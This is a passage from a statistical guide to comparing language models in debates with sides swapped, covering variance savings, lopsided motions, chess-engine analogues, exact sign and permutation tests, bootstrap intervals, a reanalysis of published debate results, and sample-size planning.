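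Independence can fail if the debaters are too predictable. In a chess test that Michel (2019) discusses, two identical copies of a program searched a fixed number of positions before every move. The games in each pair were perfectly correlated, and every pair came out even. Two nearly identical language models that always choose the most probable next word could likewise produce almost the same debate twice, with the same side winning each time. Adding some randomness to their word choice makes this less likely.

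### How many debates pairing saves

Pairing gives a more precise result than using a new motion every time and tossing a coin for the sides, given the same number of debates. Lower variance, the average squared distance of a result from its mean, means a more precise result. The number of debates needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance.

Take two models of almost equal strength, so that d is close to zero, and let p be the probability that the easier side wins. In a swapped pair, A wins one debate with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Each result, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). The pair score is half the sum of the two results, so its variance is

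¼ × [p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)/2.

With random sides on separate motions, A wins half the time, however much the motions favor one side. Each result then has variance 1/4, and the average of two has variance 1/8. The variance for a swapped pair is 4p(1 − p) times as large, where p is the probability that the easier side wins. If p is 80%, this factor is 0.64, so 64 debates in swapped pairs are as precise as 100 debates with random sides.

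The saving comes from removing the luck of the draw. The variance of a debate with random sides has two parts:

¼ = p(1 − p) + (p − ½)².

The first part is the uncertainty that remains once the sides are known, and the second comes from not knowing which side A will get. At p = 0.8 the two parts are 0.16 and 0.09, and pairing eliminates the second. Having A argue PRO on exactly half of the separate motions would also eliminate it, but only if PRO were equally easy on all of them.

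The error calculation also has to treat each pair as one result. mmt (2020) made this point in *Repeating games with switched colors reduces Elo error*, posted on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers. Rating programs such as Ordo treat the two games of a reversed pair as separate, so they overstate the error. A match of 100 games should count as 50 results, each worth 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 points. An organiser who runs swapped pairs but analyses them as separate debates gains precision but reports error margins that are too wide.

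### Lopsided motions are costly even in pairs

Lopsided motions do not make a difference between the models easier to detect. Although the variance of a pair, 4p(1 − p), falls as p rises, the difference the organiser wants to detect shrinks even faster.

A contributor to *Drawkiller Openings Project* (2018), another TalkChess thread, gave the extreme case of an opening set that contains only the moves 1. f3 e5 2. g4, after which Black can give checkmate at once. Every reversed pair ends 1–1, even if one program is far stronger, so the pair scores have zero variance but give no information about the programs' relative strength.

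For less extreme cases, the model gives the exact cost. A small difference in strength d raises A's expected pair score by p(1 − p) × d, which is d/4 on a balanced motion but only 0.16d at p = 0.8. What matters is the square of this lead divided by the variance:

[p(1 − p)d]² / [p(1 − p)/2] = 2p(1 − p)d².

The number of debates needed to detect the same d is therefore proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)] with swapped pairs. It is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)]² with random sides on separate motions, where the variance stays at 1/8. In the table, 100 stands for the number needed on perfectly balanced motions.

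| Easier side wins | Side advantage (Elo) | Debates needed in swapped pairs | Debates needed on separate motions, random sides | Pairs relative to separate motions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 60% | 70 | 104 | 109 | 96% |
| 70% | 147 | 119 | 142 | 84% |
| 80% | 241 | 156 | 244 | 64% |
| 85% | 301 | 196 | 384 | 51% |
| 90% | 382 | 278 | 772 | 36% |

At 80%, pairing cuts the number of debates needed from 244 to 156, but balanced motions would cut it further, to 100. Lopsided motions also require more debates when only sweeps are counted, because they produce fewer sweeps. In the earlier table, A's share of sweeps stayed at 76%, but the number of sweeps fell from 54 per 100 pairs on balanced motions to 29 on the most lopsided ones.

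Balanced motions are therefore worth choosing, but an organiser needn't search for perfect balance, because motions up to about 60–40 require almost no extra debates. The choice should also suit the comparison's purpose. A comparison meant to cover everyday disputes would do so less well if it dropped every question with a popular answer.

### What chess programmers have measured

Chess programmers have tested pairing on far more games than any debate experiment has produced. They start from prepared openings so that the games differ, and play each opening twice, with colours reversed the second time. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes to their free chess engine (a program that plays chess) this way, on a system called Fishtest.

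Because chess games can end in draws, the new version has five possible scores in a pair of games: 0, ½, 1, 1½ and 2. The pentanomial model, described in Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, analyses how often each score occurs. The older trinomial model treats every game as a separate win, draw or loss. A pentanomial score of 1 can come from two draws or from one win for each version, just as a score of 0.5 can arise in several ways in a debate with four verdicts.

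Stockfish's developers also publish pair results, reporting that version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. The sweep formula for debates, which assumes no draws, would give a ratio of only about 1.7 for a 44-point gain. It doesn't apply to chess because an engine can win a pair with one win and one draw.

*Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (Michel, 2018) started a discussion of how much the pentanomial analysis reduces error. Laskos replied with matches between two versions of Stockfish. The pentanomial error was 1% smaller than the trinomial error when the engines examined 10,000 positions per move, 6% smaller at 300,000 and 8% smaller at 3 million. Laskos equated the 8% reduction to about 17% fewer games. Michel then found a 15% reduction in variance in games with ordinary time limits.

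These savings are modest because the openings were fairly balanced. When sides are random and there are no draws, A's two results in a pair have a correlation of −(2p − 1)², and pairing reduces the variance by the same proportion. At p = 0.6 that is only 4%. Michel derived a similar relation for chess. If ρ is the correlation within pairs, the openings' advantages to one colour have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of roughly

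350 × √(−ρ × (1 − share of draws)) Elo points.

For the Fishtest games, the formula predicted a typical value of 73 points. Michel checked this by grouping the games from about 150 tests by opening, which gave an average of 106 results for each of 40,457 openings. He measured 71.7 points directly. Laskos had obtained about 70 from a much smaller experiment, with 100 games on each of 100 openings. The close agreement suggests that, in these games, the openings explain the correlation between the two games in a pair, which are otherwise independent. The same kind of check for debates would need dozens of debates on every motion.

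Without draws, pairing would reduce the variance by about 4% for a 72-point advantage. Two thirds of the Fishtest games were draws, which leaves less variation from other causes, so the formula gives a reduction of about 13%.

Laskos repeated the test with only the openings that Stockfish rated as almost exactly even. Pairing still reduced the variance by 9%, compared with 12% for the full set. One likely reason is that the ratings were unreliable. Their correlation with the results was only 0.52 in Laskos's smaller experiment. Debate organisers probably can't recognise balanced motions by reading them either. A safer method is to run a pilot in which two copies of one model debate each candidate motion, with the speaking order balanced. Since the copies are equally strong, PRO's win rate shows how lopsided the motion is.

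Chess programmers have nevertheless moved towards unbalanced openings. In August 2021 Fishtest adopted a set that favours White, and Pohl (2021), in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, expected draws to fall from about 90% to about 50%. When nine games in ten are draws, it is hard to tell from balanced openings which engine is stronger. Giving White an advantage makes one engine play for a win and the other for a draw. Laskos, in *Opening testing suites efficiency*, estimated that the best openings of this kind would reduce the number of games needed about fourfold at a draw rate of 85%, and about tenfold above 90%.

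Pohl's *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* reports matches between the engines Stockfish 16 and Torch 1. With two balanced sets of openings, about 91% of games were draws, and Stockfish led by 15 and 24 Elo points. With a set that moderately favoured White, draws fell to 57% and the lead grew to 85 points. Pohl warns that openings with an even larger advantage produce too many 1–1 pairs and shrink the lead again, but there is little evidence of this over the range tested. In the longest matches, of 3,000 games each, the lead fell only from 80 to 75 points as draws went from 55% to 35%, and a change that small could easily be due to chance.

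A debate judge who must name a winner cannot declare a draw, so lopsided motions have no such benefit. The chess results would be relevant only if judges could declare draws and often did.

### How lopsided debate motions are

The only available estimate of side advantage for a large set of debates comes indirectly from Carro and colleagues' 2025 study. The judge in that study tended to favour the same position on a question whichever model defended it. That position won an average of 84.5% of verdicts in the simultaneous format and 85.9% in the sequential one.

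If we take these percentages as p, the side advantage is about 300 Elo points, roughly four times the spread measured for chess openings. Swapped pairs would then need about half as many debates as random sides on separate motions, but still about twice as many as balanced motions.

This is only a rough guide, and several features of the study probably make p higher than it would be for ordinary motions. The researchers started with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same after rewording, which may have removed many of the most evenly balanced questions. Some of the remaining questions have an obvious answer, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. A single judge gave all the verdicts and had to decide which position was right, so its verdicts could reflect its own opinions as well as the arguments. Carro and colleagues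 suspect that those opinions played a substantial part.

The statistic is also inflated because it counts whichever position won more often on each question. Even if every question were balanced and the verdicts were independent, it would average 58% with the simultaneous format's 24 verdicts per question and 61% with the sequential format's 12. Differences in strength between the models lower the statistic, since a strong model sometimes wins from the harder side.

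An average also doesn't show how much p varies between motions. If p is 0.95 on half of them and 0.75 on the other half, the average is 0.85, but a pair on a 0.95 motion gives only about a quarter as much information as a pair on a 0.75 motion.

Organisers can get a better estimate from their own results. When two models are about equally strong, the probability that a pair ends in a sweep is 2p(1 − p), half of the ratio 4p(1 − p). Doubling the observed share of sweeps therefore estimates how many debates pairing needs, as a fraction of the number needed with random sides on separate motions. If 30% of pairs are sweeps, pairing needs about 60% as many debates, and if half are, it saves none. The doubling rule holds even when some motions are much more lopsided than others.

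## Testing whether one model is better

In the invented match that opened the discussion of scoring, A won both debates on 22 motions and B on 7. Two equally good models would occasionally produce such a lead by luck, and a significance test calculates how often. Three tests suit swapped pairs:

| What the organiser has | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| One verdict per debate | Exact sign test on the sweeps |
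| Several verdicts per motion, ties or point margins | Sign-flip permutation test on the pair scores |
| Dozens of motions, many with uneven scores, and a need for a margin of error | Paired t-test, or a bootstrap that resamples motions |

All three treat a motion, with all its debates and verdicts, as one observation.

### The exact sign test on sweeps

The sign test has three steps.

1. Count each model's sweeps and set the splits aside.
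2. Call the total number of sweeps n and the larger of the two counts k.
3. Calculate the probability that a fair coin lands heads at least k times in n tosses, and double it.

In symbols,

p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If the formula gives more than 1, p is 1. Doubling allows for the fact that either model could have led. For 22 sweeps against 7, p is 0.008, so equal models would rarely produce a gap this wide.

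A fair coin is the right comparison because equally strong models are equally likely to sweep, even when the motion favors one side. Splits don't affect p.

Statistics programs often list this calculation as McNemar's exact test, which compares two yes-or-no results for the same subject. In 2026, Carro and colleagues used it to compare judges' answers before and after a debate. Judges who switched from wrong to right counted in favour of debate, those who switched from right to wrong counted against it, and the rest did not count. For swapped pairs, the subject is the PRO side of a motion, and the two results are whether PRO won when A argued it and whether it won when B did.

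| | PRO won with B | PRO lost with B |
|---|---|---|
| PRO won with A | split | A sweeps |
| PRO lost with A | B sweeps | split |

McNemar's test compares the two cells in which the results differ, and those are the sweeps.

The p-value is lowest when one model takes all n sweeps. A fair coin lands heads n times in a row with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 1/2ⁿ = 2^(1−n). This is 0.0625 for five sweeps and 0.031 for six, so a match needs at least six decisive pairs to produce a significant result at the 5% level, even if it covers hundreds of motions.

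| Sweeps in total | Narrowest significant lead | p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – |
| 6 | 6–0 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 8–1 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 10–2 | 0.039 |
| 15 | 12–3 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 21–9 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 33–17 | 0.033 |

When running McNemar's test in software, it matters whether the "exact" option is chosen. The older version of the test squares the difference between the two counts, divides by their sum and compares the result with a chi-square distribution. For 5–0, that gives 25/5 = 5 and a p-value of 0.025, which would wrongly count as significant.

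Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, applied the exact test to each pairing of their four models. The difference between the two models was significant in all six pairings in the simultaneous format and in five of the six in the sequential format. The sequential results are less reliable because the models did not always swap sides between the two debates.

### The sign-flip permutation test

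When each motion has several verdicts, counting only the motions where one model wins every verdict discards information, because a model that wins three verdicts out of four has done better than one that wins two. The permutation test uses the size of the lead on each motion.

1. For each motion, subtract ½ from A's pair score. The result is A's lead, which is negative if B did better.
2. Add up the leads.
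3. Reverse the sign of some of the leads, which amounts to exchanging the two models' names on those motions, and add them up again. Do this for every possible choice of motions.
4. The p-value is the share of these totals that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

With n motions, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which motions to reverse, including reversing none. Beyond about 20 motions, a program usually draws 10,000 or more of these choices at random instead of trying them all. It should then add 1 to both the number of extreme totals and the number of draws before dividing the first by the second, so that p is never zero.

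Suppose A and B debate eight motions, with four verdicts on each. The arithmetic is easier if we measure A's lead on each motion as the number of verdicts it won minus two, which is four times the pair-score lead.

| Motion | Verdicts for A | Pair score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | +2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | +2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | +2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | +2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.75 | +1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.75 | +1 |
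| 7 | 3 | 0.75 | +1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.25 | −1 |

The leads add up to 10. If all eight were positive, they would add up to 12, and each minus sign lowers the total by twice the size of the lead. A total of 10 or more can therefore include at most one minus sign, on a lead of size 1. Five choices of signs give such a total, one with no minus signs and four with a single minus on motion 5, 6, 7 or 8. Reversing every sign in these gives five more choices, with totals of −10 or less. There are 2⁸ = 256 choices in all, so p = 10/256 = 0.039.

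The sign test is weaker on the same data. Counting only the motions on which A won all four verdicts gives 4–0 and p = 0.125. Counting which model led on each motion gives 7–1 and p = 0.070. With one verdict per debate, however, the two tests are identical, because every sweep gives the same lead and every split gives none.

### Exchanging names for the whole motion

The permutation test starts from the hypothesis that the two models are interchangeable, so the records of a motion would have been just as likely with the names swapped. On motion 1, for example, A would have been as likely to lose all four verdicts as to win them. The size of the lead may depend on the motion, the judge or anything else, but either model is equally likely to hold it. If the motions are also independent of one another, all 256 choices of signs are equally likely, and the real result is one of them. The test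 needs no assumption about how lopsided the motions are or how the scores are distributed, but related motions may not be independent.

The test also needs a balanced schedule. If a program exchanges the names A and B in both debates of a swapped pair, the relabelled records still describe a swapped pair, because each model still argues PRO once and CON once. If it exchanges the names in only one of the two debates, the records show A arguing PRO twice or CON twice, which cannot happen under the design. A program that shuffles individual debates across motions therefore compares the real result with results from a different experiment, in which sides are assigned at random.

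Exchanging the models' names debate by debate, instead of pair by pair, can hide a real difference. Moniri and colleagues ran 25 swapped pairs between the open-weight models Llama-3-70b and Mixtral-8x7B. Llama won both debates on six motions, and each model won one debate on the other 19, so the correct p-value is 0.031. Exchanging names debate by debate treats the total score of 31–19 as 50 coin tosses and gives p = 0.119. Most of the chance variation in 50 tosses could not have occurred in the experiment, because any advantage Llama got from its side in one debate went to Mixtral in the other.

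Shuffling single verdicts can also produce false alarms. Suppose the judge reads every debate twice, once in each order, and reaches the same verdict both times. The second reading adds no information, but a program that flips each verdict separately counts it as new evidence. On balanced motions, about 17% of comparisons between equal models would then be significant at the nominal 5% level. Carro and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2026, when several panels of judges assessed the same debate. They used a version of McNemar's test that keeps related verdicts together.

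### Interchangeable models and equally strong ones

The hypothesis that two models are interchangeable is different from the hypothesis that they are equally strong on average. A model could be excellent at arguing for a change and poor at arguing against one, yet be as strong on average as a model that argues both sides equally well.

Suppose model A is a specialist that argues PRO well and CON badly, and model B is an all-rounder. On motions where two copies of B would each win half the time, A wins 80% of its debates against B as PRO and 20% as CON. B therefore also wins 80% as PRO, because it faces A's weak CON. Each model wins both debates on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the motions, so the average pair score is ½, and the test gives false alarms no more often than it should. This is the right behaviour for someone who wants to know which model is better overall.

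But the swapped pairs alone cannot show that A is a specialist, because two identical models would produce the same results on motions that favour PRO. Having each model debate a copy of itself can distinguish the two cases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, with separate strengths for PRO and CON, PRO wins about 94% of the debates between two copies of A and 50% of those between two copies of B.

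Real models have similarly uneven strengths, which a single overall comparison can hide. In their 2025 sequential debates, Carro and colleagues rated GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash almost equal overall, but GPT-4o was notably ahead when they separately rated arguments that matched each model's prior beliefs.

With one verdict per debate, an average pair score of ½ always means that both models are equally likely to sweep. With several verdicts, the average can be ½ even when one model leads on more motions. Suppose A wins both readings of its debate as PRO and one of the two as CON on two thirds of the motions, for a score of 0.75, and loses all four verdicts on the remaining third. A's average is exactly ½, yet it leads on twice as many motions as B. After 60 motions, a typical count would be 40–20, and a sign test on who led would give p = 0.013. It would be correct to conclude from this that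 A wins more motions, but wrong to conclude that A has the higher average.

The permutation test on scores is more reliable, since 40 small leads and 20 large deficits cancel out, but it still gives too many false alarms when there are few motions. With only six, A leads on all of them 8.8% of the time, and the test then gives p = 0.031. It therefore wrongly rejects the hypothesis of equal averages about 9% of the time instead of 5%. The excess shrinks as the number of motions grows. An organiser with few motions should describe a significant result as evidence that the models are not interchangeable, and look at the scores before claiming more.

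### The paired t-test and the bootstrap

A p-value doesn't show how large a difference might be. For that the organiser needs an interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of experiments. The paired t-test supplies one with little effort. If s is the standard deviation of the n pair scores, then

t = (average pair score − ½) / (s/√n),

and the 95% interval is the average score plus or minus a multiple of s/√n. The multiple is 2.36 for eight motions, 2.06 for 25 and close to 1.96 for hundreds. The difference is significant at the 5% level if t is beyond that multiple in either direction.

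The t-test assumes that the average score follows a bell curve, which is reasonable when there are many motions but not when there are only a few. For the eight scores above, which have an average of 81%, it gives p = 0.011, much lower than the permutation test's 0.039. Its confidence interval runs from 60% to 103%, which goes past the highest possible score of 100%.

The bootstrap replaces the bell curve with resampling. A program draws n motions at random from the n in the experiment, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the debates and verdicts of a motion together and calculates the average score of the new set. After 10,000 repetitions, it discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages, and the range of the rest is the interval. For the eight scores, the interval runs from about 62% to 97%.

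Carro and colleagues used a bootstrap of this kind in 2026. In one experiment, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time. Because answers on the same topic may resemble one another, the researchers resampled whole topics instead of single answers. The resulting interval ran from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

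Resampling can only repeat outcomes that occurred in the experiment. Suppose A sweeps five of 25 motions, B sweeps none and the other 20 are split. B then sweeps no motion in any of the 10,000 repetitions. The interval runs from 52% to 68%, which seems to rule out equality, but the exact test gives p = 0.0625. If A sweeps every motion, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. When there are few decisive pairs, the exact tests should settle whether there is a difference, and the interval is only a rough guide to its size.

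### Thirty-six comparisons from 2024

Moniri and colleagues published the outcome of nearly every debate, so their results make a good exercise. Their nine models are long out of date, and the ranking is now only of historical interest. A model won a motion only if it won both debates on it, and the model that won more of the 25 motions won the pairing. They did not test whether the lead could be luck.

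The table gives their published counts, with winners in the rows and losers in the columns. A dagger marks pairs whose difference is not significant at the 5% level under the exact sign test.

| | Llama-3-70b | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70b | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-2-13b | Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-13b | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13–0 | 14–1 | 21–0 | 24–0 | 24–0 | 24–0 | 23–0 | 24–0 |
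| Llama-3-70b | | 5–0 † | 9–0 | 6–0 | 13–2 | 11–0 | 17–0 | 23–0 |
| GPT-3.5 | | | 2–1 † | 3–0 † | 7–0 | 5–0 † | 13–0 | 18–0 |
| Llama-2-70b | | | | 2–1 † | 7–0 | 9–0 | 12–0 | 13–0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | | | | | 5–0 † | 8–1 | 13–0 | 11–0 |
| Llama-2-13b | | | | | | 6–0 | 8–0 | 14–0 |
| Llama-2-7b | | | | | | | 6–2 † | 9–0 |
| Vicuna-13b | | | | | | | | 3–0 † |

The test separates 28 of the 36 pairs, before correction for multiple comparisons. Eight of the 28 involve GPT-4, which clearly beat every opponent. Of the eight pairs the test doesn't separate, three ended 5–0 and just missed the threshold. A t-test would have separated all three (p = 0.022 each), raising the count to 31.

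At the other extreme, GPT-3.5 beat Llama-2-70b by 2–1, with 22 splits. The p-value is 1, because three decisive pairs cannot divide more evenly than 2–1. Under the original rule, this result counts as a win for GPT-3.5, just as the 24–0 result against Vicuna-7b counts as a win for GPT-4.

The appendix's list of individual debates does not always agree with the table. It has 22 wins for GPT-4 over Llama-2-13b, while the table has 24. It also includes a win for Llama-2-13b over Llama-3-70b on a motion that the two models split. Neither discrepancy changes the outcome of a test.

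A difference in the scoring rule matters more. The stated rule requires two wins to win a motion, but the table often counts one win and one tie as enough. If only two wins count, Llama-2-7b's result against Llama-2-13b becomes 0–5 and its result against Mixtral becomes 1–7. Both then fail the sign test, leaving 26 separated pairs. The permutation test avoids this choice by giving a win and a tie a pair score of 0.75. It separates the same 28 pairs as the published table when applied to the debates in the appendix.

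Moniri and colleagues also had each of the nine models debate a copy of itself, where any difference in score must be luck. The published scores include 3–1, 3–2 and 0–2, and none of the nine is close to significant. A 2–1 lead between different models is much like these leads between identical ones.

In these comparisons, only 22 of 225 pairs produced a sweep. In the rest, the same side won both times or the debates were tied. That side also spoke in the same position both times, so the advantage of the side can't be separated from the advantage of the position, but together they decided the great majority of the debates. Some of the splits may also have come from copies that wrote nearly the same speeches twice. A swapped pair on these motions gave little information about two models of similar strength. Among the 28 pairings without GPT-4, only 38% of the motions had a winner.

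The test also affects how to interpret the check with a second judge. When Llama-3-70b judged Llama-2-13b's debates, the winner changed only in the pairing with Mixtral, where the score went from 0–5 to 8–4. Neither score is significant (p = 0.0625 and 0.39), so neither judge had established a winner. The number of significant results is more informative. By the published scores, Llama-2-13b differs significantly from seven of its eight opponents when GPT-4 judges, and from five when Llama-3-70b does. One of those five is Llama-3-70b itself, for which the summary gives 0–6 but the appendix gives 2–4. Using the appendix's score would reduce the number to four.

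### Reporting the result

A reader needs the number of motions, each model's sweeps, the number of splits and ties, the average pair score with its interval, and the p-value and the name of the test. The organiser should choose the test before seeing the verdicts, because trying all three and reporting the lowest p-value raises the false-alarm rate.

For the match between Llama-3-70b and Mixtral, a full report might be: "Over 25 motions, each debated twice with sides exchanged, Llama-3-70b won 62% of the debates (95% interval 53% to 71%, paired t). Llama-3-70b won both debates on six motions, Mixtral won both on none, and each model won one debate on the other 19 (exact sign test, p = 0.031)." The interval is approximate because only six motions had the same winner in both debates.

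The win rate can't be interpreted without the number of splits. GPT-3.5 won 52% of its debates against Llama-2-70b, with an interval from 45% to 59%, but 22 of the 25 motions split. When the same side nearly always wins a motion, any two similar models will have win rates close to 50%, so this result is not good evidence that the two models are about equally strong.

GPT-3.5 won two of the three sweeps. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for its share of sweeps runs from 9% to 99%. Using the formula for sweeps to convert this to Elo, GPT-3.5 could be anywhere from about 200 points weaker than Llama-2-70b to about 400 points stronger. The win rate is precise for these motions and this judge, but the match is very weak evidence about the difference in strength. Finding no significant difference here therefore doesn't show that the models are equally strong.

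## How many debates are needed

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70b debated 25 motions and produced only three sweeps between them, too few for any score to be significant. An organiser can avoid this by calculating the sample size beforehand from the smallest lead worth detecting, the variance of the pair scores, the significance level and the power.

### Deriving the sample size

The unit of analysis is the motion, as in the significance tests. Let δ be A's true lead, which is its expected pair score minus ½, and let σ² be the variance of pair scores across motions. A's average pair score over N motions has a standard error of σ/√N, which is the typical distance between that average and A's expected pair score.

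For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the observed lead must exceed 1.96 standard errors. But the observed lead varies around δ, and in 20% of experiments it falls more than 0.84 standard errors below it. If the other 80% are to be significant, δ has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.80 × σ/√N and solving for N gives

N = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × σ² / δ².

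Here α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and the two z values are the corresponding points on the bell curve, 1.96 and 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.85. Raising the power to 90% increases this to 10.5, which requires a third more motions.

On balanced motions with one verdict per debate, the pair score of two similar models has a variance of 1/8. A 50-point Elo gap corresponds to a win rate of 57.15%, so δ is 0.0715. The required number of motions is then N = 7.85 × 0.125 / 0.0715² = 192, or 384 debates. The table shows the results for other gaps, along with the number required by the exact sign test on sweeps.

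| Elo gap | Win rate | Motions | Debates | Debates with the exact sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,187 | 2,370 | about 2,440 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 192 | 384 | about 410 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 | 100 | about 115 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 15 | 29 | 36 |

The formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a good approximation in the first two rows but a poor one in the last. With only a handful of sweeps, the possible p-values are far apart, and the exact test has to use the largest one below 5% as its cutoff. For a 200-point gap, the test has only 70% power with 15 motions (30 debates) and needs 18 motions to pass 80%. An exact calculation or a simulation is therefore better when planning fewer than about 50 motions.

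The same equation, solved for δ, gives the minimum detectable difference:

δ = 2.80 × σ/√N.

With N balanced motions, the smallest gap that can be detected reliably is about 0.99/√N. That is 9.9 percentage points (70 Elo points) with 100 motions and 5 percentage points (about 35 Elo points) with 400. Moniri and colleagues used 25 motions, so they could at best reliably detect a gap of about 145 Elo points. In practice the gap had to be larger, because so many of their motions were lopsided.

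### Lopsided motions and the count of sweeps

Suppose the easier side wins 80% of the time when the models are equally strong. A model that is 50 Elo points stronger then wins 84.2% of its debates on the easy side and 25.0% on the hard side. Its average is 54.6%, so δ falls from 0.0715 to 0.0461, while the variance of a swapped pair falls from 0.125 to 0.08:

N = 7.85 × 0.08 / 0.0461² = 296 motions, or about 590 debates.

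With random sides on separate motions, each debate has the full variance of ¼, and detecting the same gap takes about 920 debates. The multipliers in the earlier table of lopsided motions are exact only for very small differences, but they give nearly the same figures, 600 and 940. If the easier side wins 85% of the time, as Carro and colleagues' 2025 results suggest, swapped pairs need about 750 debates.

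An organiser who has run a pilot may find it easier to start from sweeps. Let q be the share of sweeps that A would win. The number of sweeps required is

[1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (q − ½)².

The first term uses the variance of a fair coin, because the significance test assumes the models are equal. The second uses the variance of a coin with the bias the organiser hopes to detect. For q = 0.6, the formula gives 194 sweeps. If 40% of pairs are decisive, getting 194 sweeps requires 194/0.4 = 485 motions, or 970 debates. An exact test needs slightly more.

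The pair scores give the same result. A sweep puts the score half a point from the middle and a split puts it in the middle, so the variance is the decisive share divided by four, here 0.4/4 = 0.1. A's lead is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.04, and the main formula gives 491 motions. So many are needed because winning 60% of the sweeps corresponds to a gap of only 35 Elo points.

### A calculator error that halves the sample

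Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies the same formula to two models that answer the same questions. When each answer is right or wrong, the variance of the difference is

σ_D² = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)],

where p_A and p_B are the two success rates and ρ is the correlation between the models' results on the same question. The more often both models succeed or fail together, the smaller the variance. On 40 comparisons between open-weight models, taking the pairing into account reduced the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15 at the median.

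The formula applies to debates in the same way as McNemar's test does, with the difference scored as +1 if A sweeps, −1 if B sweeps and 0 if they split.

Many people would instead use a standard power calculator, which can give too small a sample, as Kotawala shows. Suppose one model answers 65% of questions correctly and the other 60%, with a correlation ρ of 0.3. The correct sample for 80% power is 1,028 questions. According to Kotawala, G\*Power, the R package pwr and the formula in Cohen's 1988 textbook all return 736. A user who knows that pairing reduces the number of questions needed may then multiply 736 by 1 − ρ and get 515, about half the correct number.

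The mistake is to multiply 736 by 1 − ρ, because 736 accounts for the variance of only one model's results, and the difference between two models includes the variance of both. Two separate groups would need about 1,470 questions each, and multiplying that by 1 − ρ gives 1,030, almost exactly the correct number. Kotawala says the common tools make this mistake easy, but doesn't claim that published evaluations have made it. An evaluation with this error would have a power of about 51% instead of 80%.

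Kotawala also checked that the correct formula gives its stated power on real answers. For three pairs of models whose accuracy differed by 6 to 10 percentage points, Kotawala randomly drew the number of questions the formula prescribed, ran McNemar's test and repeated this 1,000 times. The difference was significant in 80% to 83% of the trials. With 20% fewer questions, the share was 69% to 72%, and with 20% more, it was 88% or 89%.

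In this check, the program drew from the full set of results, so the true difference and correlation were known. The check confirms the arithmetic, but an organiser who guesses these inputs badly will still get the wrong sample size.

One input that is easy to overlook is similarity between motions. If A is better than B at economics, ten motions about taxes tell the organiser less than ten unrelated ones. Survey statisticians multiply the sample size by a design effect,

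1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of motions per topic and r is the correlation between leads on the same topic. With ten motions per topic and a correlation of 0.05, the 192 motions for a 50-point gap become 278. In one of Kotawala's comparisons on MMLU-Pro, a test with about 860 questions in each of 14 subjects, a correlation of just 0.036 raised the requirement from 433 questions to 13,621. Many motions spread over many topics are therefore much better than many motions on a few.

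### More motions, repeated debates or more judgments

Pair scores vary for three reasons. A may be better than B on some motions and worse on others. The models write different speeches each time they debate the same motion. And a judge may reach a different verdict when it reads the same debate again. If σ_M², σ_G² and σ_E² are the variances from these three sources, an organiser who runs R swapped pairs on each motion and collects J judgments of every debate has an average score with variance

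(σ_M² + σ_G²/R + σ_E²/(R × J)) / N.

A new motion reduces all three parts, a repeated debate reduces the last two, and another judgment reduces only the last. If new motions take no extra effort to produce, adding one is always better than repeating a debate.

Suppose the three variances are 0.02, 0.07 and 0.035, which add up to the 0.125 used above. A debate costs $1 and a judgment 10 cents. The table shows what is needed to detect a 50-point gap, first if motions are free and then if each costs $4 to write and check.

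| Swapped pairs per motion | Judgments per debate | Motions | Debates | Total cost, free motions | Total cost, $4 motions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 192 | 384 | $422 | $1,190 |
| 1 | 2 | 165 | 330 | $396 | $1,056 |
| 1 | 5 | 149 | 298 | $447 | $1,043 |
| 2 | 1 | 111 | 444 | $488 | $932 |
| 4 | 1 | 71 | 568 | $625 | $909 |

When motions are free, a second judgment of each debate saves a little money, but a fifth costs more than it saves. Debating each motion several times is worthwhile when motions are expensive.

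When the number of motions is fixed, repeating debates can reduce the uncertainty only so far. With 25 motions and these variances, even unlimited repeats would leave a minimum detectable difference of 2.80 × √(0.02/25) = 7.9 percentage points, or 55 Elo points. This limit applies to claims about motions in general. If the organiser only wants to know which model is better on those 25 motions, σ_M² no longer contributes to the error, and repeats can reduce the uncertainty as far as the budget allows.

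*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared the first two sources for many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers, and found that the variation from generating different answers usually exceeded the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison with one answer per problem could establish a difference of about 8 percentage points at the 5% level. Averaging over many answers per problem lowered this to between 2 and 4 points.

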